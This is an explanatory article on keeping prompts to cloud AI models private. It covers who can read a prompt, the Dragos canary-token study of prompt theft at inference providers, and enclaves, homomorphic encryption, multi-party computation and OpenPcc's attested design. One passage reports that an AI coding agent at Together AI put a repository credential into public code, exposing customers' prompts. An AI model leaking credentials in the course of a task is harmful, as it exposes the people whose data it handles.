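# Private use of cloud AI models through confidential computing and attested enclaves

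## Who can read a prompt sent to a cloud model

Confidential computing is a way of running software so that the owner of the computer cannot look into it. Processors that support it set aside part of the memory, encrypt it, and block every other program on the machine from reading it. The technique developed among businesses that wanted to rent servers without trusting the company that owned them. Graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models, now support it too, and several companies use it to offer chatbots designed to keep even the operator from reading what people write.

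The strongest AI models are too large to run on a phone or an ordinary laptop, so the text a person types, called the prompt, is sent to a data centre. A server there runs the trained model on the prompt, a step known as inference, and sends back the answer. Several companies may handle the text along the way, and on an ordinary service each of them can read it, which creates demand for private chatbots.

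### The path of a prompt

Suppose a person types a question about a medical test into an app on a phone. The text is unencrypted on the phone, so anyone who can unlock the phone can read it. The app then encrypts the prompt with TLS, the standard that also protects online banking, and sends it. The owner of a café's Wi-Fi or the phone company can see which service the phone contacted, when, and roughly how much it sent, but can't read the prompt.

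TLS protects a prompt only until it reaches the server at the other end of the connection. Often that server belongs to a gateway, meaning an app or reseller that passes prompts on to other companies. The gateway decrypts the prompt, calculates the charge, picks a company to run the model and encrypts the prompt again before sending it on. Every gateway along the way can read the entire prompt and response, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

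Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on three kinds of AI system, including a gateway built on the program LiteLLM, and said that such systems attract intruders because they gather credentials and data access in one place. Those intruders wanted credentials and free computing power more than conversations, but anyone who controls a gateway can read the conversations too. Some gateways are malicious from the start. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* summarises a test of 28 paid and 400 free gateways, in which 17 (about 4 per cent) accessed cloud keys that the researchers had planted. Most of the gateways tested were free, so the result is weak evidence about the large commercial ones.

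The prompt next goes to the inference provider, a company that runs models on its servers for others. The provider decrypts the prompt again so that its software can check the request and feed it to the model. Engineers with administrator rights can read the text there, as can an intruder who obtains the same rights. Providers also keep copies for routine purposes such as finding bugs or investigating abuse. Together AI, for example, stored samples of customers' prompts in a private repository for software testing. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into the company's public code. An outsider used it to download the samples without needing to break into a server that ran a model. Most of the samples dated from four days in June and July 2026.

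A provider may also pass the prompt to a subcontractor, with or without telling anyone. Many providers rent their machines from a cloud company, which controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several tenants. On an ordinary machine, whoever controls the hypervisor can copy a tenant's memory. Cloud companies generally keep records of who had access and forbid their staff to copy tenants' memory, but these measures don't make copying impossible.

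A court can obtain prompts without access to the machines by ordering a company to hand over what it holds. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. That duty ended in September. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. OpenAI objected, citing the privacy of its users, who were not parties to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI said the earlier order to keep chats did not cover business customers whose prompts it had agreed never to store.

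### Why encryption does not cover the whole path

Services often advertise that they encrypt data "in transit and at rest". A service can do both and its staff can still read every prompt. Encryption in transit is the TLS described above, which ends at each server. Encryption at rest protects the data on the disk if someone steals the drive, but a running server has already unlocked its disk, so an intruder on that server can read the files as the server does.

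A language model splits the prompt into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers and multiplies those numbers by billions of others. The server normally does this with unencrypted numbers, so it must decrypt the prompt and hold it in working memory, usually together with the decryption key. Some mathematical schemes can work on encrypted data, but they require far more computation, and ordinary chatbots do not use them. On a normal server, a person with enough control over the machine can therefore read the prompt while the model processes it, even if the company encrypts it before and after.

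### Promises and technical barriers

The prompt's usual protection at that moment is the provider's promise not to train models on customers' text, or to delete it after a set period. The strictest common form is zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. These promises differ a good deal between companies. *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, March 2026) compared several providers' terms. Anthropic offered ZDR, for example, while the Chinese AI company MiniMax had no public equivalent, and its policy allowed it to use customers' data to improve its algorithms.

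A provider that promises not to train on prompts may still store them. OpenRouter, a large gateway, has separate settings for training and storage, and it allows storage by default. A user who switches off only training can still have prompts sent to providers that store them.

A company that promises not to keep or use a prompt can still read it. A technical barrier removes that ability, or at least makes reading the prompt difficult and expensive. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, describes ZDR in security engineers' terms as a promise and not a control. The promise still has value. A company that breaks it risks lawsuits and the loss of customers, and a company that keeps it has no old prompts for a thief or a court to find, as the OpenAI case showed. But customers have hardly any way to check that the company is keeping its promise, and the promise does not bind an intruder.

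### The Dragos study

In November 2026 the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos published a large test of such promises. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, its chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), reported that the company had seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, false secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt carried unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Because each secret appeared in only one place, any use of it meant that a person or program had read the prompt.

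The method detects only readers who act on what they find. A thief who copied prompts without using them, or an employee who read them out of curiosity, would have left no trace. The results are therefore a minimum, and the number of breached providers can't be used to estimate how common breaches are.

Dragos found intruders inside three providers. None of the three knew until the researchers told them, and the earliest breach dated from mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in the largest breach, the intruder took every request Dragos sent to that provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred keys, and the intruder tried some of them within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the intruder must have been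 copying traffic where it first arrived. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos thinks the intruder almost certainly copied those too.

At the other two providers, some of the stolen prompts carried the ZDR mark. Moore wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An intruder on the server can copy a prompt as it comes in, while ZDR concerns what a company stores afterwards, so the providers may have kept their word in these cases.

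Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one inference marketplace, which Dragos did not name, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected the requests they received. The sellers appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the researchers' servers. The same person tested several planted keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a separate gateway, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling its customers. If the gateway had promised those customers ZDR, the promise would have bound only the gateway, not the marketplace or its sellers.

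The researchers also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the seeded prompts sent to its models. Among requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. The lab's systems also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell its models, so those prompts had reached the lab. Dragos's write-up did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax.

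On 24 November, MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The company switched the mechanism off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

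One episode in the Dragos study tests that account. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent a certain prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That may be right, but the person could also have found the rest of the link in a log like the one MiniMax described. The evidence shows that part of the prompt was kept for more than three weeks after the request, which a customer who had asked for ZDR would not have expected. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told its customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

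On 22 November OpenRouter, the gateway through which many customers reach these companies, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter included some of the 125 only as a precaution. It notified the customers who might be affected and said that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It also began to adapt Dragos's method for regular use and to check network routes for hidden forwarding. By 1 December it had not said which three providers it removed. OpenRouter now requires "appropriate assurances and validation" before an endpoint can regain the ZDR label, which suggests that the label had rested on little until then.

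### What an enclave changes

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's owner and other software. Engineers call everything outside the enclave the host, including the rest of the machine and its owner, and treat all of it as a possible attacker. If a provider runs the model inside an enclave, and the user's app encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it, then the gateway, the provider's staff and the cloud company cannot read it. The intruder who copied requests on arrival would have obtained only encrypted text. This protection works only if the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the enclave. If a gateway decrypts the prompt before passing it on, the gateway can read it even though the model runs in an enclave.

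A company could falsely claim to use an enclave, so the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of which code and settings the enclave started with. The user's app can check this statement before sending anything. Someone who relies on ZDR sends the prompt first and learns of a failure later, if a researcher happens to find it.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for prompts to stay private. On an ordinary service, it includes nearly everything that the gateway, the provider and the cloud company run. With an enclave, it can shrink to the chip, the code inside the enclave and the software that checks the attestation. A fault in any of these can still expose prompts. Phala, which sells inference on attested hardware, was one of the companies that published an incident report after the Dragos study.

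### Against whom do I need protection?

A user has to answer this question before comparing services, because different answers call for different protections. Someone who mainly objects to a company training its next model on their prompts may be content with a no-training promise from a company that has a reputation to lose. Using that company's service directly also avoids the gateway and the resellers behind it. Dragos calls this the smallest exposure available from a cloud service.

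Lawyers and journalists who worry about court orders mainly need to know whether anyone keeps a copy of their prompts. A promise of zero data retention (ZDR) helps if the provider honours it, and an enclave helps if its code stores nothing. The enclave's operator can still receive legal demands for any data the service does hold.

Promises protect least against intruders, dishonest resellers and prying staff, so people who fear these have the most reason to look for a technical barrier. But the barrier is in the data centre, so it does nothing against a partner or employer who has access to the phone and can read the whole conversation on its screen.

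## Choosing between a home machine, encrypted computation and attested hardware

People who do not want to rely on a provider's promise can run a model at home, which keeps their prompts off other people's computers. To use a model too large for a home machine, they have to send their prompts elsewhere. Two kinds of cryptography let a server work on text it cannot read, a relay can hide who is asking, and an enclave uses hardware to shield the text. These options differ in whom the user must trust and in how large and fast a model they allow. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and its speed in tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.

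### A model on one's own computer

Free programs such as Ollama download open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can copy and use, and run them on the user's own computer. No provider or gateway receives the conversations, but the user has to trust the operating system, the program and any add-on that sends text elsewhere, such as a web search tool. A thief or housemate who gets into the computer can still read saved conversations.

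A home machine's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Home users often compress models to about half a byte per parameter, so a 26-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 13 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop or gaming PC. The largest open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters and would need over 500 gigabytes at the same compression.

SvelteBench, a public test of how well models write code for the web framework Svelte, includes a compressed 26-billion-parameter model that ran through Ollama at 12.3 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but its average answer was long and took about two minutes. The model scored 94.4 per cent, against 97.8 per cent for a version hosted by its developer, so compression may have slightly reduced its accuracy. Almost 40 models scored 100 per cent, so the test is too easy to show how far a home model falls behind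 on harder work.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server returns an encrypted answer, and only the user has the key. Unless somebody breaks the cryptography, the server learns nothing about the input, the output or any value in between, as Kun (2026) explains in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*.

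A toy version shows how this is possible. Suppose the user's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt 12, the user's device adds a random multiple of the key, say 7 × 1,001, and gets 7,019. To encrypt 30, it adds 4 × 1,001 and gets 4,034. The server receives only these two results, adds them and returns 11,053. The device divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, which is 42, the sum of 12 and 30. Multiplication works too. If the server multiplies the two numbers instead, it returns 28,314,646, and the device divides this by 1,001 to get a remainder of 360, which is 12 × 30.

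This version is easy to break, because anyone who guesses a few of the original numbers can work out the key. Real schemes also add a small random error to every encrypted number. The errors grow with each calculation, and if they grow too large, the answer is wrong. The server must therefore repeatedly run a slow step called bootstrapping, which reduces the error without decrypting anything.

Language models also need functions other than addition and multiplication, for example to turn scores into probabilities. Under FHE, the server approximates these functions with long chains of additions and multiplications. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems for private inference in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that these functions account for most of the overhead, although they take little time on an ordinary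 server.

Encrypted computation has improved quickly from a low starting point. In 2025, *EncryptedLLM* still measured its speed on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues) described a system that runs Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware.

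### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography group at KU Leuven in Belgium, released a research preview called Bel-0. It runs Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted data, using eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. Belfort's chief executive, Laurens De Poorter (2026), wrote in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens a second. By the company's count, that is more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes.

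Bel-0 is roughly 70 times slower than a normal chatbot and costs more than 600 times as much to run, according to WIRED figures cited in 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026). A 100-token answer takes about a minute. The encryption hardly changes what the model writes. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in a test of 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model in 0.028 per cent of cases.

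Bel-0 accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, and keeps no memory of earlier questions. The preview also lacks the secrecy that the design is meant to provide. According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, all users share one secret key, and the company has published the starting value used to generate it. Anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt can therefore decrypt it. On the demo page, Belfort invites visitors to try "a sensitive question" but also warns them, "Do not submit real sensitive data."

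The company chose a shared key because each separate key requires about 45 gigabytes of extra key material on the server. Testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys, so this problem looks solvable. Even with separate keys, the provider would see when a request arrived, how large it was and which network address it came from. The provider could also run a different model from the one it advertised, since Bel-0 doesn't prove that the server did the right calculation. The user must trust the mathematics and the app that encrypts the prompt, but needn't trust the provider to keep the text secret.

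Belfort is aiming for models of 27 and 70 billion parameters next. For now, the home model on SvelteBench is three times as large as Bel-0 and about seven times as fast, and the user's prompts never leave the computer.

### Splitting the prompt between servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) divides the work among servers run by separate organisations, so that no single server has access to the prompt. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses a two-server version, in which the user's device splits each number into two random-looking shares. Suppose the arithmetic starts again from 0 after 99. The device could split 12 into 71 and 41, and 30 into 55 and 75. One server adds 71 and 55 and gets 26, while the other adds 41 and 75 and gets 16. The device adds their results and recovers 42. Neither server's shares reveal anything about the original numbers, because every other pair of shares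 was equally likely.

The protection fails if the operators compare their shares, so the user must trust them not to collude. Most systems also assume that each server follows the agreed procedure. MPC is slow because multiplying two secret numbers takes extra work and some of a language model's functions require the servers to exchange messages many times. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters this way, needed about five minutes per token. Ma and colleagues improved on the best earlier system for graphics processors by a factor of 1.24 to 1.50, which is useful, but live chat would require a much larger gain.

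Among the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, the largest model with standard cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. They projected that a 70-billion-parameter model would need minutes to hours per token. Their collection ended in July 2026, before Bel-0. They found the published speeds hard to compare because only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had test conditions similar enough for a direct comparison. Users can't adopt MPC on their own, because the provider has to run it.

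### Hiding the sender

A relay can remove the user's name and network address from a prompt and forward it among many other people's prompts. This works at nearly normal speed with any model whose provider accepts the relay's traffic, including closed models. The simplest relay is a gateway that can read everything. A better design encrypts the text so that the relay can't read it, while still hiding the sender's identity from the provider. The user then has to trust the two companies not to combine their records.

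Hiding the sender works for a general question about a common illness, but it does little for a contract or a doctor's letter, because the text itself names people. The keys that Dragos planted in its prompts would have been just as useful to a thief if Dragos had sent the prompts anonymously.

### Attested enclaves

Users of an enclave must still trust the chip, the enclave's code and the attestation check, because the hardware decrypts the prompt, whereas under FHE the server never has the readable text. The enclave's guarantee is weaker, but a model inside it runs at close to its usual speed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which enclaves added less than 7 per cent computing overhead.

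That figure doesn't hold for every workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H200 and found a high overhead for short prompts in small batches. The overhead fell as the prompts and batches grew, which favours busy services.

Good speed also depends on a confidential GPU, a graphics processor that can join the enclave. *SpliTEE* (2026) ran a small model in an enclave on a main processor alone and found it about 14 times slower than on an unprotected graphics processor. The main processor was already 13 times slower without the enclave, so most of the delay came from using a main processor instead of a graphics processor.

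An enclave performs ordinary calculations, so the size of the model depends on the provider's hardware. Companies can use enclaves to offer much larger models than a home computer can run. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere sells such a service to businesses. A closed model is available in an enclave only if its owner agrees.

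### Combining an enclave with ordinary processors

Some designs keep only part of the work inside the enclave. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents one such design, Talaria. The user's prompt goes into an enclave that holds no copy of the model's main parameters. When a step requires those parameters, the enclave disguises its numbers and sends them to an ordinary graphics processor, which multiplies them by the parameters. The enclave does the rest, including choosing each token.

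Suppose the enclave needs to multiply 12 by a parameter, 3, that only the provider knows. During set-up, it had the graphics processor multiply a public number, 10, by the parameter and received 30. It now generates a secret factor, 5, and masks the 12 by adding 5 × 10 = 50. It sends the result, 62, to the processor and gets back 186. Subtracting 5 × 30 = 150 leaves 36, the product of 12 and 3. With single numbers, the enclave could easily calculate the parameter. Talaria uses long lists of numbers and reveals too few products during set-up to calculate the parameters from them alone.

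The team tested the protection on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In its main comparison, an attack recovered more than 97 per cent of the tokens in unprotected prompts, but an average of 1.34 per cent with Talaria, and the model's answers did not change. Talaria was also faster than giving each user a separate enclave with a full copy of the model, but that is a weak comparison because many users can share one enclave.

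Talaria assumes that the provider follows the procedure and only tries to learn from what it sees, so it offers no guarantee against an intruder who changes the provider's software. It also excludes physical attacks, supply-chain tampering and side channels, which are leaks through by-products of computing such as timing. Because the enclave receives too little information to calculate the parameters, its masks can't cover every part of the data, and the paper acknowledges that some information could in principle remain exposed. The low recovery rates are good evidence that Talaria resists the attacks the team tried, but a better attack might recover more.

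Other hybrids slow the model down more or add noise. *SecureInfer* (2025) reached 8.44 tokens per second and took about twice as long as an unprotected graphics processor. SpliTEE adds random noise to the numbers that leave the enclave. It produced an 800-token answer in 36 seconds, compared with 83 seconds when the whole computation ran inside a main-processor enclave. A provider with confidential GPUs can probably do better by keeping the whole model inside the enclave. Hybrids make more sense for providers that lack these chips or want to keep their parameters out of the enclave.

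### Which option fits which threat

The table gives a first choice for each worry. The limit of 30 billion parameters is a rough figure for a good home computer, and more expensive machines can run larger models.

| Main worry | A model of up to about 30 billion parameters is enough | The work needs a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains on prompts | Home machine | Direct account with a no-training promise |
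| The provider links questions to a name | Home machine | Relay that hides the sender |
| Intruders, resellers or staff read prompts | Home machine | Attested enclave |
| A court orders the provider to hand over prompts | Home machine, though a court can also order its owner to produce saved chats | Attested enclave whose code stores nothing |
| An attacker can tamper with the provider's chips | Home machine | No practical cloud option yet, since FHE is too slow at this size |
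| Someone has access to the user's phone or computer | Secure the device first | Secure the device first |

Enclaves are the wrong choice for someone whose home model already does the job well, such as summarising letters or sorting notes. Sending that text to a data centre means trusting more companies and hardware for little gain. Enclaves are also a poor choice for someone hiding from a government that could gain physical access to the server or compel its owner to help. That person is better off keeping the text out of the cloud, even if the home model gives worse answers.

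The owner of a closed model may not offer it in an enclave. People who need that model can remove names and other identifying details before sending the text, or accept the provider's contract. Anyone whose app never checks the attestation is still relying on the provider's word, whatever hardware the provider uses.

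## How a model runs inside an enclave

An AI service can involve three parties. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes what each one wants. The model owner wants to hide the model's architecture and its parameters, also called weights, since anyone with a copy could run the model. The user wants to hide prompts and answers. The service operator, which supplies the machines, wants to assure the other two that it can't see any of this.

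One company often plays two of these roles, and an open-weight model has no secret parameters. An enclave can also protect the model without protecting the user. In one arrangement the paper describes, the operator decrypts each prompt before passing it to the enclave, so the operator can read it.

### Process enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program. Everything else on the machine, including the operating system, stays outside the enclave. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but developers often have to adapt their software, and programs can run more slowly. These problems held back SGX, according to *EnclaveX*.

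AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Ordinary programs run in it unchanged.

Large models need a confidential virtual machine because they need a GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of Nvidia's H100, explains that Nvidia's confidential mode works only with this kind of enclave. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, is part of the operating system and holds the keys for communicating with the GPU, so it must be inside the enclave. SGX leaves the operating system and its drivers outside.

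The drawback is that the trusted computing base now includes a whole operating system and any way of logging in to it. Many data centres manage their programs with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. The hardware still protects the memory from outside access, but an administrator working inside the machine can act as its most powerful user.

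*EnclaveX* addresses this problem by giving secrets to one program instead of the whole virtual machine. The user writes a policy listing the permitted software and gives it to a key service, which runs in its own enclave. After the virtual machine and GPU pass attestation, a component of the virtual machine's operating system takes a fingerprint of the AI program. The key service releases the decryption keys only if the fingerprint matches the policy. The operating system also blocks attempts to copy the program's memory.

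In the published tests, this extra layer did not encrypt the program's memory separately, so its protection against an administrator depended on the operating system enforcing those rules. The team also used a pre-production Intel system and had to skip part of the attestation check. The tests are therefore stronger evidence of the approach's speed than of its protection against a determined administrator.

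### OpenPcc

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that handles a request from start to finish on hardware anyone can buy. Its prototype runs Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on an Intel server with TDX and one Nvidia H100. The design has five main components:

- The inference node is a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. It runs the model and is the only place outside the user's device where the prompt is readable.
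- The gateway sends encrypted requests to a suitable node and stores recent attestations for reuse.
- The client runs on the user's device, checks the node and encrypts the prompt.
- The verifier, which Intel runs in the prototype, checks evidence from the processor and the GPU and signs one statement covering both.
- The artifact log publishes reference values for the software that the nodes should be running.

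The design also sends traffic through another company's relay to hide the user's network address from the gateway.

### Starting the virtual machine

Before any prompt arrives, the host's hypervisor starts the inference node. The host could start an altered version that records prompts, so the processor measures the virtual machine's firmware, the first software to run in it. The measurement is a hash, a short value calculated from all the code that changes if even one character is changed. The firmware then measures the operating system before starting it. The host can still start altered software, but it can't make the processor report the original measurement.

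The processor also generates a new encryption key for the virtual machine. A circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns, so the data is readable inside the processor. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) explains that the host has no access to the key. A hypervisor that copies the memory therefore gets only encrypted data. The processor also stops the host's software from secretly changing that memory.

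The virtual machine still needs the host's disks and network. It encrypts data before placing it in a shared part of memory, where those devices can read it. The host can delay this traffic or shut the virtual machine down, because confidential computing protects secrecy but doesn't guarantee availability.

### Adding the GPU

The operator switches on the GPU's confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU restarts. Several small processors inside the GPU then start in sequence, and the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on their firmware before running it.

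Next, the GPU blocks the host from most of its registers, the small storage locations through which a computer controls a device. Gu and colleagues tested this barrier on an H100 by trying to read about 4.2 million positions, as an attacker on the host might. About 8 per cent returned data in normal mode, compared with 0.02 per cent (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what these registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they must stay accessible.

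The GPU also reserves most of its memory as a protected region that the host cannot read. It is safer to assume that this memory is unencrypted, although sources disagree. *OpenPcc* describes it as encrypted, but Gu and colleagues, who give a more detailed account of the hardware, describe the data as readable inside the GPU. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model parameters from theft, explains that the GPU only controls access to the memory. The parameters are left unencrypted because the GPU reads them constantly, and decrypting them each time would slow it too much. The memory chips are hard to reach because they share a sealed package with the GPU, but Nvidia's security promise does not cover attackers who open the package.

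The host could attach a tampered GPU or imitate one in software, so the virtual machine must check that the GPU is genuine and unaltered. The driver and the GPU establish a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU then signs a report containing fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The signing key depends on a secret that Nvidia placed in the chip during manufacture. Software in the virtual machine compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values and checks with Nvidia's servers that the GPU's certificates are still valid. If both checks pass, it can let the GPU start work.

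### Moving data to the GPU

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, and the PCIe connection between them passes through hardware that the host controls. The virtual machine therefore encrypts each piece of data and puts it in a staging buffer, a shared area of ordinary memory. The GPU copies the encrypted data from there and decrypts it inside its protected region. Results return the same way. Both sides keep a counter that changes with every message, so decryption fails if the host resends an old message.

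Gu and colleagues found that this system protected most content but exposed some information about the traffic. The host could see the status of certain commands and could estimate the size of large transfers from their timing. It could also change some unencrypted signals, which might let it repeat or skip commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

Their study provides less evidence about the route that matters most to users, which carries prompts and parameters through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. Key parts of CUDA are closed source. The researchers could see it requesting keys and calling encryption functions, but they had to infer much of the rest. Their evidence is consistent with encrypted prompts but doesn't establish that CUDA encrypts everything it should.

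### Loading and protecting the model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose keeping the program that handles readable data as small as possible. This program decrypts the model and the prompt, runs the model and returns the answer. Programs outside the enclave fetch files and handle network connections, and they can communicate with the enclave through only one channel. If the user's app encrypts the prompt for the enclave, these outside programs have access only to encrypted data.

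A small program is easier to audit. It also contains no secrets of its own, so its source code can be public, and the same program can load many different models. Anthropic's paper describes this as a design, not a working service. With today's confidential GPUs, the small program would still need an operating system and a driver inside the virtual machine, so the trusted computing base would be much larger than the program.

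A closed model's parameters can stay encrypted in ordinary cloud storage until an enclave needs them. The paper describes how the enclave gets the decryption key:

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
2. The enclave sends the public key to a key server as part of its attestation.
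3. The key server checks that the attestation describes approved hardware and software.
4. It encrypts the model's key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the model's key and uses it to decrypt the parameters.

Running the key server with the cloud company is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the model owner's cloud account could change the server's rules and obtain the key. The cloud company might be able to do the same. The owner can instead run the key server on its own machine, but this requires considerable security work. The strictest option is to put the key server inside an enclave too, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This is harder to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down. A RAND report cited in the paper calls for isolating keys this way for models whose theft would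 be especially dangerous.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an experimental project with Tinfoil in which the model owner checks the enclave before releasing the key, and the user checks it before sending a prompt. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard that ties model parameters to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

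Model owners have a commercial reason to adopt this technology, which could bring more closed models into enclaves, but some products mainly meet model owners' needs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a "bare-metal" option in which an AI lab controls a whole server in someone else's data centre. The data centre's owner cannot see the model or the prompts. The lab still runs the software, so this does not by itself stop the lab from reading prompts.

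A service that uses an open-weight model can skip the key exchange. It should still check the fingerprint of the model's files, or the host could replace them with a different model.

### Sending a prompt and receiving an answer

When an *OpenPcc* node starts, it creates a public key and a matching private key that stays inside the virtual machine. The attestation includes a hash of the public key. Without this hash, an attacker could forward a genuine attestation but substitute their own key, and the user's device would encrypt the prompt for the attacker. The device therefore checks that the key matches the attestation before sending anything.

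The client and the node then use their keys to agree on a secret that the gateway can't work out. In a toy version, each side raises 5 to the power of its private number and shares only the remainder after division by 23. The node, whose private number is 7, gets 78,125 and publishes the remainder, 17. The client, whose private number is 3, gets 125 and sends the remainder, 10.

The client raises the node's 17 to the power of 3 and gets a remainder of 14. The node raises the client's 10 to the power of 7 and also gets 14. The gateway has seen 17 and 10 but neither private number. With numbers this small, it could find the secret by trying every possibility. OpenPcc uses a related method with numbers more than a hundred digits long, which leaves far too many possibilities to try.

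The client encrypts the prompt with a key derived from the shared secret. The gateway can read only what it needs to deliver the request, such as which node should receive it. The node decrypts the prompt inside the virtual machine, splits it into tokens and sends them through the staging buffer to the GPU.

As the GPU writes the answer one token at a time, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store, called the KV cache, is almost as sensitive as the prompt, since earlier research cited in *OpenPcc* showed that an attacker can use it to reconstruct what a user wrote. The node encrypts the answer and, before sending it, deletes the readable prompt, the cache and any temporary keys for that request. It writes nothing to disk. To continue a conversation, the user's app must resend the earlier messages.

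The GPU needs to erase data too, because another program may later use the same memory. In confidential mode, one of the GPU's security processors overwrites freed memory with zeros. After a reset, it deletes the encryption keys and clears the protected memory before the host can access it again.

OpenPcc's design has some weak points. A node keeps the same private key until it restarts, so an attacker who stole that key could decrypt any traffic recorded since the node started. The client also accepts processors that Intel reports as running out-of-date security software. The team tested the whole system on one physical server, so the tests give little evidence of how it would run across a large data centre. The gateway ran outside any enclave, but this doesn't expose prompts because the gateway has no keys to decrypt them.

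### Using several GPUs

An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the largest open-weight models would fill at least seven, even when compressed. Nvidia's first confidential software allowed each virtual machine to use only one GPU, which ruled these models out.

A later mode, Protected PCIe, let one virtual machine use several H100s. It encrypted traffic between the main processor and the GPUs. To preserve speed, it did not encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so someone able to intercept that connection could read or change the data.

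Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink traffic as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a TDX server with eight B200s. The GPUs had about 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, more than 1,400 in total, and the largest model tested had 397 billion parameters. With careful configuration, confidential mode reduced the number of tokens produced per second by only 1 to 3 per cent.

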